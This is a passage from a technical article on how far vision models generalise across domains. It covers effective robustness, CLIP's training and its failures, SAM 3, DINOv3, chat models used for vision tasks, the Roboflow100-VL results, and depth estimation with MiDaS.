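Before CLIP, hardly anything produced a gain of that size on ordinary photographs. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, 86 of which used techniques meant to improve robustness. Most of these techniques had no effect on robustness to natural shifts. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, three of which had an effective robustness of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points. The model that scored 1.1 was trained on Google's collection of 300 million images, but another network trained on the same collection scored −0.23, so a large dataset was not enough by itself.

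A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image were 6.7 points above the line on a test with neighbouring video frames, but on average they were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary networks they came from. They were above the line only because their accuracy on the standard images had fallen so much.

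Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 trained models and extended the finding to other tasks. For satellite images from later years, a straight line explained 98% of the variation in transformed accuracy between models (R² = 0.984). For CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set of small photographs, it explained 99.7%. On several of these shifts, training for longer, changing the settings or adding data from the home domain moved a model along the line but not off it. A fitted line predicts the size of the loss, whereas the theory in the previous section only limits how large it can be. But fitting the line requires collecting labelled data from the new domain and testing many models on it.

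### Where the line breaks

The tissue images from different hospitals in WILDS are an exception. In Miller and colleagues' tests, models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Adding random noise to small photographs also weakened the relationship between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the altered ones, to an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93.

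Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can even be inversely related. They took ten networks trained on the tissue images from different random seeds and retrained each network's final layer for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that were slightly more accurate at the training hospitals were less accurate at the new one. The differences at the training hospitals were small, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 final layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These versions covered a wider range of accuracies and showed the trade-off much more clearly.

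A shortcut can produce this pattern, as in the pneumonia experiment with unequal hospitals. Teney and colleagues found inverse relationships, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

They also showed how earlier studies could have missed the trade-off. It disappeared when they plotted all ten networks on one graph and included only the versions trained for ten passes. Comparing many architectures may not help, because different architectures often learn similar things. Because of the trade-off, a developer who keeps only the version with the best home score may discard the one that would work best at the next hospital.

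Errors in the training labels are another possible cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels combined with features irrelevant to the right answer can be enough to make the correlation negative. To fit a wrong label, a model has to give weight to those features, and it makes errors when they change. They prove a lower limit on the resulting error for simple linear classifiers.

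### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered the pairs by searching for 500,000 words and phrases and keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*.

1. The system takes a batch of 32,768 images with their texts.
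2. One network, the image encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network, the text encoder, turns each text into a list of the same length. The system scales every list to length 1.
3. For each image i and each text j, it computes the cosine similarity s_ij, which is 1 if the two lists match exactly. A batch has about a billion combinations, of which 32,768 are correct.
4. For each image, it converts the similarities into probabilities over all the texts in the batch:

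 p_ij = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)

5. It adjusts the weights of both networks to raise the probability of the correct text, p_ii. It does the same in the other direction, from each text to the images.

The objective is called contrastive because an image has to match its own text better than the others. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 to one of two texts and 0.25 to the other, a temperature of 0.01 (the lowest that training allowed) gives the first text a probability of 99.3%.

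Zero-shot classification uses the same similarities to give each image the class whose phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", matches it best. The wording affects accuracy, partly because a class name alone can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. Adding "a photo of a" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 such phrases added another 3.5.

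Zero-shot use of this kind still relies on some knowledge of the target. Radford and colleagues used phrases like "a satellite photo of a" for satellite images, which is a mild form of domain adaptation. They also admit that they repeatedly checked results on large labelled datasets while developing CLIP, and a user with a new task would not have those labels.

CLIP's confidence also needs adjusting for each domain. Without a temperature, the similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 would become probabilities of 51% and 49%. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that probabilities taken from CLIP's raw similarities were close to uniform on several datasets. They note that a temperature tuned on one domain often fails on another. Their method sets the temperature without labels, by matching CLIP's probabilities to those of a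 conventional classifier. It then combines the two models to estimate the classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data from a new domain. The estimates were wrong by 6.5 points on average, against 6.7 for the best method that used no outside model. When SigLIP, a similar model, replaced CLIP, the error was 7.3 points, so the benefit of a web-trained reference model was small at best.

### Good at sketches, poor at tumours

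Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on several variants of ImageNet and compared it with EfficientNet-L2, a leading classifier trained for ImageNet. They also tested a version of CLIP with a new final layer trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test images | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, final layer trained on ImageNet | EfficientNet-L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
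| Original ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | 88.3 |
| Rebuilt test set (ImageNetV2) | 70.1 | 75.9 | 80.2 |
| Photographs that fooled an earlier network (ImageNet-A) | 77.2 | 75.3 | 84.9 |
| Art and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 88.9 | 84.2 | 74.7 |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 72.3 | 66.2 | 68.5 |
| Sketches (ImageNet Sketch) | 60.2 | 57.4 | 47.6 |

Some of the variants have fewer classes than the original, which makes them easier, so only accuracies in the same row can be compared fairly. EfficientNet-L2 leads by 12 points on the original photographs, but CLIP leads by 14 on renditions and 13 on sketches. Across seven natural shifts, zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted images.

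Training the final layer on ImageNet removed most of this advantage. It raised accuracy by 9.2 points on the original images but lowered it on four of the five variants. Accuracy on the rebuilt test set rose, but by less than the line predicts, so effective robustness there fell from 5.7 points to 1.3. A small local adjustment can make a general model better in one domain and worse in others, which matters to anyone who adapts a model at one site and then shares it with other sites.

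CLIP did far worse on specialised images. The next table compares the accuracy of one version zero-shot and with a final layer trained on labelled images from the task.

| Task | Guessing | Zero-shot | Final layer trained on the task | Labelled training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images | 10% | 59.9% | 98.2% | 10,000 |
| German traffic signs | about 2% | 50.3% | 92.5% | 26,640 |
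| Tumour in lymph-node tissue | 50% | 58.8% | 85.8% | 294,912 |
| Distance to the nearest car | 25% | 23.1% | 64.7% | 6,770 |
| Number of objects in a scene | about 13% | 24.3% | 57.8% | 2,000 |

The guessing rates assume classes of equal size. Both columns of results use the same backbone. Its features contained much of the information needed to recognise land use and traffic signs, but the class names alone were not enough to extract it. For these two tasks, CLIP is much better evidence for a reusable backbone than for reusable weights. Even with a trained final layer, CLIP did poorly at judging distances and counting.

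These scores are old, but one of CLIP's failures still helps explain its robustness. CLIP was 88% accurate on handwritten digits, while a simple classifier using the raw pixels reached 92.5%. When Radford and colleagues searched the training data, they found almost no images that looked like those digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve brittle generalisation and instead depends on training data so varied that most test images are familiar.

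### Images, captions or training method?

CLIP was trained on more images, and more varied ones, than earlier classifiers, with a contrastive objective and with captions instead of class labels. Fang and colleagues (2022) separated these factors in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. One of their datasets, ImageNet-Captions, pairs ImageNet photographs with text, which let them train with captions without changing the images. They ruled out the number of images, the language and the contrastive objective as explanations for the large gain in robustness, but replacing the ImageNet photographs with images from the web collection YFCC changed robustness substantially. Captions still help indirectly, because they make it easy to assemble a large and varied training set.

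Miller and colleagues' theory of the line fits this result. In their simplified setting, models fall on the line because the training data contain no information about the direction in which the new domain differs. Extra pretraining data might contain that information, and a model that uses it can rise above the line. The theory doesn't distinguish between a model that learned a general rule from varied images and one that was simply trained on many images from the test domain.

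### Had CLIP already seen the test domains?

Near-duplicates of test images in the training data explain very little of CLIP's accuracy. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for near-duplicates of images from 35 test datasets. On average, they found them for 3.2% of a dataset's images. The largest estimated effect on a dataset's overall accuracy was 0.6 percentage points. They could not check their detector against all 400 million training images, so it may have missed some copies.

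In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's own training images did, then trained new models on the rest. The new models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet accuracy. CLIP's performance therefore did not come only from training images that closely matched the test images.

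This does not prove that CLIP can handle a new visual style, because removing the sketches most like the test sketches still leaves many others in a web collection. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) therefore removed whole styles, training one set of CLIP models only on natural photographs and testing them on renditions such as drawings and paintings. A significant part of CLIP's usual performance on renditions depended on having renditions in the training data.

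The two results are compatible. CLIP does generalise, since it can recognise a sketch unlike any in its training data, but it does this much better when that data includes other sketches. This is the coverage condition from the previous section, applied to styles instead of single images.

Coverage also varies by subject. Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often each concept in 17 classification datasets and two image-search datasets appeared in four collections used to pretrain CLIP models. The collections ranged from 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. Zero-shot accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so equal gains in accuracy required exponentially more examples. For instance, if every tenfold increase in examples adds five points, going from 60% to 75% takes a thousand times as many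 images of that concept.

A correlation across concepts is weaker evidence than an experiment, because common things may also be easier to recognise. But Radford and colleagues had already trained the same network on YFCC and on an equally large part of CLIP's own collection, then compared the two models on the same tests. Average zero-shot accuracy was almost identical, at 29.6% for the YFCC model and 30.0% for the CLIP-data model. On bird species, however, the YFCC model scored 19.9% and the CLIP-data model 4.5%, while on car models they scored 3.8% and 10.9% respectively. Radford and colleagues suspect that these differences reflect how many relevant pictures each collection holds, since birds are a common subject for photographers. Frequency would also help explain the poor results on tumours, because few people post microscope slides with captions.

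Web training has made the older robustness tests harder to interpret. ImageNet-C, a popular test, applies blur, compression and similar damage to ordinary photographs. Such damage was rare in ImageNet's training images but is common on the web, so a high score may only mean that a model was trained on similar images. *LAION-C* (2025) replaces these distortions with six designed to be new even to web-trained models, and compares the models with volunteers in a laboratory. The new distortions were hard for many recent models, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

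This is some of the better evidence that large models can handle images unlike those in their training data, although nobody can prove that billions of web images contain nothing similar. But the distortions are artificial, and in the tests by Taori and colleagues, robustness to artificial changes at most weakly predicted robustness to natural ones. A good score on *LAION-C* therefore doesn't show that a model will work with a new hospital's scanner.

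## How far do today's general-purpose vision models reach?

CLIP matches an image to a phrase, but many uses of computer vision also need a location. Surgical software may have to outline an instrument, and a factory camera has to detect a defect and locate it on the part. Newer general-purpose models can do much of this. Their performance depends heavily on whether the targets are everyday objects or things that people rarely photograph and caption, and on whether the user can supply a few labels.

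### Outlining an object from a click

Meta's Segment Anything models mark the exact pixels that belong to an object, a task called segmentation. With the first version, SAM (2023), a user clicks on a point or draws a box, and the model returns a map of the object's pixels, called a mask. A click on a bicycle's tyre could refer to the tyre or to the whole bicycle, so SAM can return several candidate masks. SAM 2 (2024) extended the method to video by storing features of the object from earlier frames and using them to find it in the next one.

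Because the user points to the object, the model doesn't need to know what it is. A network that has learned where objects tend to end can outline a machine part without any concept of machine parts. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the third version, gives this as the reason the first two versions worked in so many settings without further training.

They tested all three versions on 37 datasets, measuring overlap as the area shared by the model's mask and the correct one, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. With one click per object, the average overlap was 58.5% for SAM, 66.4% for SAM 2.1 and 66.1% for SAM 3. With five clicks, it was 82.1%, 84.3% and 85.1%. In a separate test on nine video datasets, with clicks on up to eight frames, SAM 3 averaged 80.9 out of 100. It scored 79.1 on the one surgical dataset, so the unusual subject made little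 difference.

These results support the strongest grade of universality, in which the same weights work everywhere, but with the large qualification that a person has to recognise each object and click on it. The 37-dataset comparison also includes no specialist models trained on each dataset, so it can't show that SAM 3 performs nearly as well as the best available models.

### Finding everything that matches a phrase

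SAM 3 can also recognise objects. The user types a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and the model outlines every match in the image.

1. An image encoder and a text encoder turn the picture and the phrase into features. Meta trained both encoders on 5.4 billion image-text pairs with a contrastive method like CLIP's.
2. Another network combines the two, so that the image's features now depend on the phrase.
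3. A set of 200 "object queries", each a learned list of numbers, searches these features. Each query proposes a box and a score for how well its contents match the phrase.
4. A separate component, the presence token, estimates the probability that the phrase applies to anything in the image at all. SAM 3 multiplies the two:

 P(query matches) = P(query matches ∣ phrase applies somewhere) × P(phrase applies somewhere)

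5. A final component turns the successful queries into masks. In video, a tracker based on SAM 2 then follows each object from frame to frame.

The fourth step reduces false alarms. Suppose someone searches for dogs in a picture that contains only a cat. The query that covers the cat may score 0.8, because the cat is the best candidate. If the presence token gives a probability of 0.05 that the picture contains a dog, the final score is 0.04.

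Users can also draw a box around one example, and SAM 3 will look for similar objects. This helps when the object has no common name.

### How Meta made the training data

To get enough labelled phrases, Meta built what Carion and colleagues call a data engine, in which SAM 3 helps label its own future training data. An AI model proposes phrases for an image, and the current version of SAM 3 draws the masks. Checkers then decide whether each mask is good and whether any matching object is missing, and people correct the failures.

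In the first phase, people did all the checking, which produced 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. The team then used these human decisions to train versions of the language model Llama 3.2 as checkers. This roughly doubled the rate of labelling, and the second phase added 122 million pairs. A third phase extended the collection to 15 datasets and to rare concepts from Wikidata, and a fourth added video. The main collection has 5.2 million images, 4 million different phrases and 52 million masks. A second collection, which the system labelled without human help, has 1.4 billion masks.

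In 88.5% of the image-phrase pairs in the main collection, the phrase does not apply to the image. The team chose many of these phrases because they were likely to mislead SAM 3. In shorter training runs, adding 30 such phrases per image raised the model's score for deciding whether a thing is present from 0.44 to 0.68, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score for outlining things that were present hardly changed (62.4 to 62.8). The phrases improved recognition, which is also what tends to fail in unusual domains.

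The data engine needed domain adaptation. The AI checker for mask quality worked well in new domains without changes, but the checker for missing objects needed some human labels from each new domain. Carion and colleagues trained a version of SAM 3 and its checkers without data from their food and drink domain, then added data from that domain labelled either by people or by machine. The machine labels were slightly less useful at first but became as useful as the human labels as more were added. SAM 3's reach therefore depends partly on which domains Meta chose to run through the data engine.

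### SAM 3 without local labels

Carion and colleagues built their own benchmark with more than 200,000 phrases. Its main score multiplies the presence score by the accuracy of the outlines. On the most carefully labelled part, SAM 3 scored 54.1, the best earlier model tested scored 24.6, and a person scored 72.8. People score well below 100 because a phrase can have several reasonable readings. For example, annotators may disagree about whether "mirror" includes the frame.

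This is a big improvement, but the benchmark doesn't test new domains, because the same data engine produced both the benchmark and the training data. The benchmark's food and drink images, for example, come from a domain that SAM 3 is normally trained on.

Older datasets from other groups provide a more independent check. On LVIS, which has many rare object categories, SAM 3's masks had an average precision (AP) of 48.5, against 38.5 for the previous best zero-shot result. In detection, AP is 100 if a model finds every object, locates each one precisely and scores correct detections above false ones. SAM 3's boxes had an AP of 56.4 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and 55.7 on COCO-O, which has the same categories under six kinds of distribution shift. Grounding DINO, an earlier text-prompted detector, fell from 45.7 on COCO to 35.3 on COCO-O. For everyday objects, SAM 3's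 results are good evidence that one set of weights can cope with a change of visual style.

Carion and colleagues report several limits of SAM 3. Without further training, it performs poorly on fine-grained concepts outside its training domains, such as types of aircraft and medical terms, especially in unusual types of images, such as thermal images. It accepts only simple phrases with one or two attributes. In video, the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of objects. Tracking up to 10 objects in real time takes two high-end H200 processors, and tracking 64 takes eight.

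A few labels can improve a model's performance on unusual images. On thermal images of dogs and people, SAM 3's AP was 61.2 with class names alone, 82.2 after fine-tuning on ten examples per class and 89.7 after fine-tuning on all the training labels. But on a set of shellfish pictures, its AP fell from 63.7 with class names alone to 58.8 after fine-tuning on all the training labels.

### One frozen backbone for many tasks

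DINOv3, also from Meta, is a pretrained backbone with about 7 billion weights. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (*DINOv3*, 2025) trained it on about 1.7 billion web images without captions or labels. They also trained smaller networks, with 21 million to 840 million weights, to imitate it.

Training uses two copies of the network, called the student and the teacher. They receive different crops of the same picture, and the student learns to produce features that match the teacher's, including features for patches hidden from the student. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Two crops of one photograph usually show the same scene, so the network learns to ignore differences in framing and keep what the crops have in common. In long training runs with large networks, the features of individual patches gradually got worse. Siméoni and colleagues corrected this by keeping the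 similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network.

With the backbone frozen and one linear layer trained on ImageNet's labels, DINOv3 was 88.4% accurate on ImageNet and 81.4% on the rebuilt test set. That is an effective robustness of about 3.5 points, compared with 1.3 for CLIP with a trained final layer. DINOv3 was also 91.1% accurate on renditions and 71.3% on sketches. It learned from images alone, so captions are not necessary for this kind of robustness. (The pretraining data did include ImageNet's own images, without their labels.)

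Most computer-vision systems get their best results by fine-tuning the whole network. Siméoni and colleagues instead left the backbone unchanged and trained only a decoder, a larger kind of head that produces boxes or masks. Their system reached an average precision of 66.1 on COCO, slightly higher than any of the fully fine-tuned systems in their comparison, and 66.4 on COCO-O. On ADE20K, where a model assigns every pixel to one of 150 categories, it matched the best earlier system with an average overlap of 63.0%.

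This is strong evidence for the middle grade of universality, a reusable backbone, but not all the local adjustments were small. The ADE20K decoder has 927 million weights, more than SAM 3, and was trained on about 240,000 labelled images from two other collections as well as 20,000 from ADE20K. A single linear layer for the same 150 categories needs only about 600,000 weights, and it reached an average overlap of 55.9%, nearly nine-tenths of the best result. So a user with modest resources can get most of the benefit from the frozen features.

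Comparing the two Meta models also shows how much local labels improve results on ordinary photographs. SAM 3, prompted with class names, scores about ten points below the DINOv3 system on COCO. On Cityscapes street scenes, its average overlap was 65.2%, compared with 81.1% for DINOv3 with a linear layer trained on Cityscapes labels. The test conditions differed, so these gaps are approximate. SAM 3 is a strong zero-shot model, but even on common subjects it is not near the best available level by the strict definition.

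### Chat models as vision systems

A multimodal chat model, such as GPT-4o, accepts images along with text. Typically, an encoder turns the image into a sequence of feature vectors, which a language model processes together with the user's words. Such a model can attempt almost any visual task a user can describe, but most chat models produce only text, so they cannot directly output a segmentation mask or a depth map.

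*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues, 2026) got around this with prompt chaining, which breaks a task into questions that a model can answer in words. To make a mask, for instance, a program can divide an image into small regions, ask what each one shows and colour the regions according to the answers. For depth, it can ask which of two regions is nearer and combine many comparisons into a ranking. The method needs only the ordinary chat interface, so it also works for commercial models whose weights are secret.

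The benchmark covered models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Meta, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None came close to the best specialist models at any task. They did notably better at semantic tasks, such as naming objects, than at geometric ones, such as judging depth or the orientation of surfaces. GPT-4o ranked first in four of the six tasks among models that do not reason at length before answering. Reasoning models such as o3 did better on geometry. Ramachandran and colleagues still call the models respectable generalists, given that they were presumably trained mostly on images paired with text. Each model handled every task with one set of weights, but none performed well enough to count as universal.

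Prompt chaining may understate a model's ability, because errors can build up over many questions. Ramachandran and colleagues found that the choice of prompts affected results, though less so for better models. But chat models also trailed when they gave locations directly. Carion and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13.4 on LVIS and SAM 3 scored 37.2, on a measure that combines recognizing whether an object is present with outlining it. The gap was much smaller in one counting test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the objects correctly in 92.4% of images and SAM 3 did so in 93.8%.

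A chat model can also use a specialist as a tool. Carion and colleagues let one write phrases for SAM 3, inspect the masks and try again, so users can make requests too complex for SAM 3 alone. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the chat model, this combination averaged 74.0% overlap on a test of requests that require reasoning. With a small version of Qwen2.5-VL it averaged 63.0%, compared with 61.3% for the best earlier system. Neither chat model was trained on this kind of task.

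OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all replaced the chat models used in these tests, so the gaps between chat models and specialist models may now be smaller.

### A hundred unusual datasets

*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) tests models on less familiar subjects. It brings together 100 detection datasets from Roboflow Universe, a website where people share data for their computer-vision projects. The datasets contain 164,149 images and 564 classes, from finger joints on X-rays to types of plastic waste. The researchers spent 1,693 hours labelling, checking and preparing them.

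The table gives AP in each domain. In the Gemini column and the first SAM 3 column, the models received only the class names. Robicheaux and colleagues trained LW-DETR, a small detector, separately on each dataset. The SAM 3 figures come from Carion and colleagues, who also fine-tuned the model on the same benchmark.

| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, names only | SAM 3, names only | SAM 3, ten examples per class | SAM 3, all labels | LW-DETR, all labels |
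|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 8.4 | 24.0 | 35.4 | 56.9 | 55.2 |
| Documents | 13.3 | 12.9 | 35.8 | 64.2 | 59.1 |
| Plants and animals | 22.4 | 23.9 | 39.6 | 60.1 | 57.0 |
| Industrial | 9.7 | 9.0 | 40.4 | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Medical | 3.5 | 2.6 | 25.7 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Sports | 11.2 | 15.6 | 40.3 | 61.5 | 56.5 |
| Other | 17.1 | 17.0 | 35.0 | 63.8 | 59.9 |
| All 100 datasets | 13.3 | 15.2 | 36.5 | 61.6 | 59.4 |

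When prompted with names alone, SAM 3 reached about a quarter of its AP after full fine-tuning. The share was about 40% for aerial images and for plants and animals, but only 5% for medical images. These results are clear evidence against the strongest grade of universality for text-prompted detection. Grounding DINO averaged 15.7 AP with names alone, so SAM 3's large lead on everyday objects did not carry over to these datasets.

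Fine-tuning on ten examples per class more than doubled SAM 3's average AP, to 36.5. YOLOv8m, a conventional small detector, reached at most 23.1 after training on the same number of examples. General pretraining therefore helps users with few labels substantially, which supports the claim that the backbone is reusable.

SAM 3's advantage shrinks as the number of labels grows. With all the labels, it beat LW-DETR by only about two points on average, and not at all on industrial or medical images. A factory with thousands of labelled pictures could use the small LW-DETR detector without losing accuracy. Each dataset would then have its own detector, and only the training procedure would carry over from one dataset to the next.

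Robicheaux and colleagues made the benchmark hard on purpose by removing datasets with common classes and looking for ambiguous names, so its averages don't represent all uses of computer vision. On ODinW-13, a group of 13 datasets from the same website, SAM 3's average AP was 61.0 with names alone and 71.8 with ten examples per class. With names alone, it scored four times as high as on the harder benchmark. Neither collection is a random sample of what companies and hospitals need.

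The chat-model figures are less certain than those for the detectors. AP is higher when a model gives correct boxes more confidence than false ones, but Gemini and Qwen often report no confidence, so Robicheaux and colleagues gave all such boxes the same confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average also fell from 13.3 to 8.6 when they prompted it for one class at a time instead of all at once. They found that newer Gemini models consistently beat older ones without fine-tuning on these datasets, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's successors would probably score above 13.3.

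### Does the test punish ignorance of labels?

A low zero-shot score can mean that a model cannot visually distinguish two things, or only that it lacks information about what the labels refer to. In one of the datasets, "block" is a volleyball move. A person asked to find every "DIP" in a set of pictures would also fail without being told that it is a joint in the finger. On this view, a test that provides only class names measures knowledge of a dataset's conventions as much as vision. The labels lack context, just as the chest X-ray lacks the patient's temperature.

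Written instructions should help if missing definitions were the main problem. Robicheaux and colleagues had GPT-4o draft a description of every class and corrected the drafts by hand. With these instructions, Qwen2.5-VL's average rose from 5.4 to 7.4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 13.3 to 6.1. The researchers suspect that training had made both models used to a rigid prompt format, so extra information would be hard for them to use. The instructions may also have been poorer than those real annotators use. The experiment therefore shows that these models made little use of definitions, and a newer chat model might do better.

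Example images in the prompt did not help much either. Gemini averaged 9.2 with examples, whether or not it also had the instructions. Some requests with many images failed and counted as zero, which may explain part of the drop. MQ-GLIP, a detector designed to accept both names and example images, scored 12.0 with or without the examples.

SAM 3 seemed to gain much more from an example, but Carion and colleagues took the example from the correct answers for the same image. On the ODinW-13 images that contain the object, the model's AP was 63.1 with a name and 82.2 with a box around one example. If an image contains only one raccoon, the box around it is the answer. The gain is relevant to a person who labels pictures with SAM 3's help, but it overstates how much an example from another picture would help.

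Fine-tuning results best support the objection. Robicheaux and colleagues held a public contest on 20 of their datasets, with ten examples per class. On the medical datasets, Grounding DINO's AP rose from 0.4 with class names alone to 23.3 after ordinary fine-tuning, and the winning team reached 42.8. The winners used a different detector with extensive pretraining and supplemented the few examples with altered images and machine-made labels. Ten examples per class are too few to train a detector from scratch, so the pretrained backbones must already have had many of the features they needed, even though zero-shot AP was near zero.

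But the objection doesn't explain the whole gap. Ten examples should be enough to show what "DIP" refers to, yet SAM 3 gained another 25 points on the full benchmark from the remaining labels. Those labels may have clarified finer conventions, such as how tightly to draw a box, but the model probably also learned from them to make visual distinctions it couldn't make before. A hospital that buys a detector also has its own conventions. If it must supply examples before the detector works, it has adapted the model, whatever the reason for the original failure.

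Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and give a model too much help. Qwen2.5-VL's published AP on ODinW-13 is 43.1, but Robicheaux and colleagues measured 30.9. They say the published test asked the model only about classes that were in each image. This removes most opportunities for false alarms, but in real use nobody knows in advance which objects an image contains.

### When does specialist pretraining pay?

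If a general backbone needs local labels anyway, it might be better to start from one pretrained on images from the field where it will be used. Satellite images allow a close comparison because Siméoni and colleagues trained a second DINOv3 on 493 million of them. They used almost the same settings as for the web version, which is also evidence that a training procedure can carry over to a very different kind of image. They then froze both backbones and trained heads for the same tasks.

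| Task | Web backbone | Satellite backbone | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree height in France, average error in metres (lower is better) | 2.17 | 2.02 | 2.42 |
| Tree height in São Paulo, average error in metres (lower is better) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Six classification tasks, average score | 81.6 | 81.1 | 79.9 |
| Causes of deforestation (one of the six) | 57.9 | 62.3 | 56.3 |
| Six segmentation tasks, average overlap | 75.9 | 75.0 | 72.9 |
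| Crop types in South Africa (one of the six) | 36.8 | 37.6 | 41.9 |
| Outlines of vehicles and other objects (iSAID) | 71.4 | 64.8 | 71.9 |

Models trained on web photographs did better at most tasks that involve recognising things from above, though identifying the causes of deforestation was an exception. Training on satellite images worked better for estimating tree height. Siméoni and colleagues think this is because estimating height depends on details of the sensor and how it records light, which models can't learn from web photographs.

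The crop result may instead be due to a difference in input. The best earlier model, Prithvi-v2, used all the available wavelengths, while both versions of DINOv3 received only red, green and blue. If crops differ mainly in the infrared, a better backbone can't make up for the missing input.

*DINO Soars* (2026) uses the web version to segment satellite images from text prompts, with no training on satellite images. In *Investigating the Generalizability of Segment Anything Model for Large-Scale Geospatial Segmentation*, Mansour, Walther and colleagues (2026) tested how well general models outline buildings in aerial photographs with a resolution of 40 centimetres and surface water in satellite images with a resolution of about 10 metres. SAM outlines objects but doesn't name them, so they combined it with CLIP and Grounding DINO, which match regions to words. They also trained small add-on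 components with a few labelled examples, and compared the general models with RemoteCLIP and RemoteSAM, which had extra training on images taken from above.

The specialist versions did better in some settings, but Mansour and colleagues conclude that they were neither necessary nor always useful compared with light adaptation or a mixture of general models. They suggest training general models on more satellite data instead of building separate ones. This supports using a reusable backbone with a small adjustment, and is consistent with the DINOv3 results on recognition tasks.

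For photographs and scans of the retina, how far general-purpose models reach again varies by task. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, compared 12 or 13 models on each of four tasks under identical training conditions. The models included RETFound, a specialist retinal-image backbone with 303 million weights, and general-purpose networks with fewer than 90 million.

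Pretraining improved results on all four tasks, by 5% to 18%. But RETFound was worth using on only one of them, grading diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale, where it was 71% accurate. On the other three, pretraining on ImageNet's everyday photographs was enough. One general network with about 28 million weights, less than a tenth of RETFound's size, had the best result on three of the four datasets.

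Some of these tasks left a specialist model little room to improve. Accuracy was above 99% for detecting swelling caused by diabetes and about 98% for sorting scans into eight classes. Grading is harder because neighbouring grades differ in small details and some grades are rare. Isztl and colleagues recommend specialist backbones only for such problems. A clinic with an easy task and enough labels can therefore start from a small general network. It would still have to test the finished classifier on images from its own cameras, because the study compared starting points for training and did not test how classifiers perform when moved from one clinic to another.

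## Which vision tasks now have a near-universal model?

Three vision tasks now each have one set of weights that works across a very wide range of domains: estimating depth from a single photograph, outlining cells under a microscope, and finding animals in wildlife-camera pictures. Developers achieved this partly by training each network to produce only the part of the answer that means the same thing everywhere, and leaving the rest to someone at the site.

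### Depth from one photograph

A depth map gives the distance from the camera to whatever appears at each pixel. A single photograph does not determine these distances, because a small object nearby and a large object far away can produce the same image. A network must estimate them from cues such as perspective and the usual sizes of objects.

Training one network to estimate depth in every kind of scene was difficult because the available labels were incompatible. Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation*, introduced MiDaS, a model trained on five collections of images. One, from a depth camera, gave distances in metres, and another, from 3D reconstructions of internet photographs, gave them in an unknown unit. The other three used stereo pairs, including frames from 3D films. Software can measure how far each point moves between the left and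 right images. This disparity is proportional to 1 divided by the distance, but the scaling factor depends on the spacing between the cameras, which is unknown for films. Processing also often shifts one image sideways, which adds an unknown constant to the disparity.

MiDaS therefore predicts inverse depth (1 divided by distance), and the training procedure corrects the scale and shift of each prediction before it calculates the loss. If dᵢ is the prediction at pixel i and dᵢ* is the label, the simplest version finds the scale s and shift t that minimise

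Σ (s·dᵢ + t − dᵢ*)²

The loss measures only the error that remains. Suppose the network predicts 10, 14 and 18 for three points whose true inverse depths are 1, 2 and 3. With s = 0.25 and t = −1.5, the predictions become 1, 2 and 3, so the loss is zero.

The version that worked best subtracts each map's median from its values, then divides them by their average absolute deviation from that median. In the example, both maps become −1.5, 0 and 1.5. This version also ignores the 20% of pixels with the largest errors in each image, so that faulty labels do not influence training.

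Training on many sources helped the model work on new datasets. Ranftl and colleagues started with a network trained on 3,600 varied photographs and tested it on six datasets it had not seen. Further training on any one of the other four collections made the average result 10% to 21% worse. For example, training on indoor depth-camera images reduced errors in one set of rooms by 32% but increased errors on street scenes by 73%. Training on all five collections reduced the average error by 19.5% with equal shares of each, and by 22.4% with a method that balanced progress across the collections.

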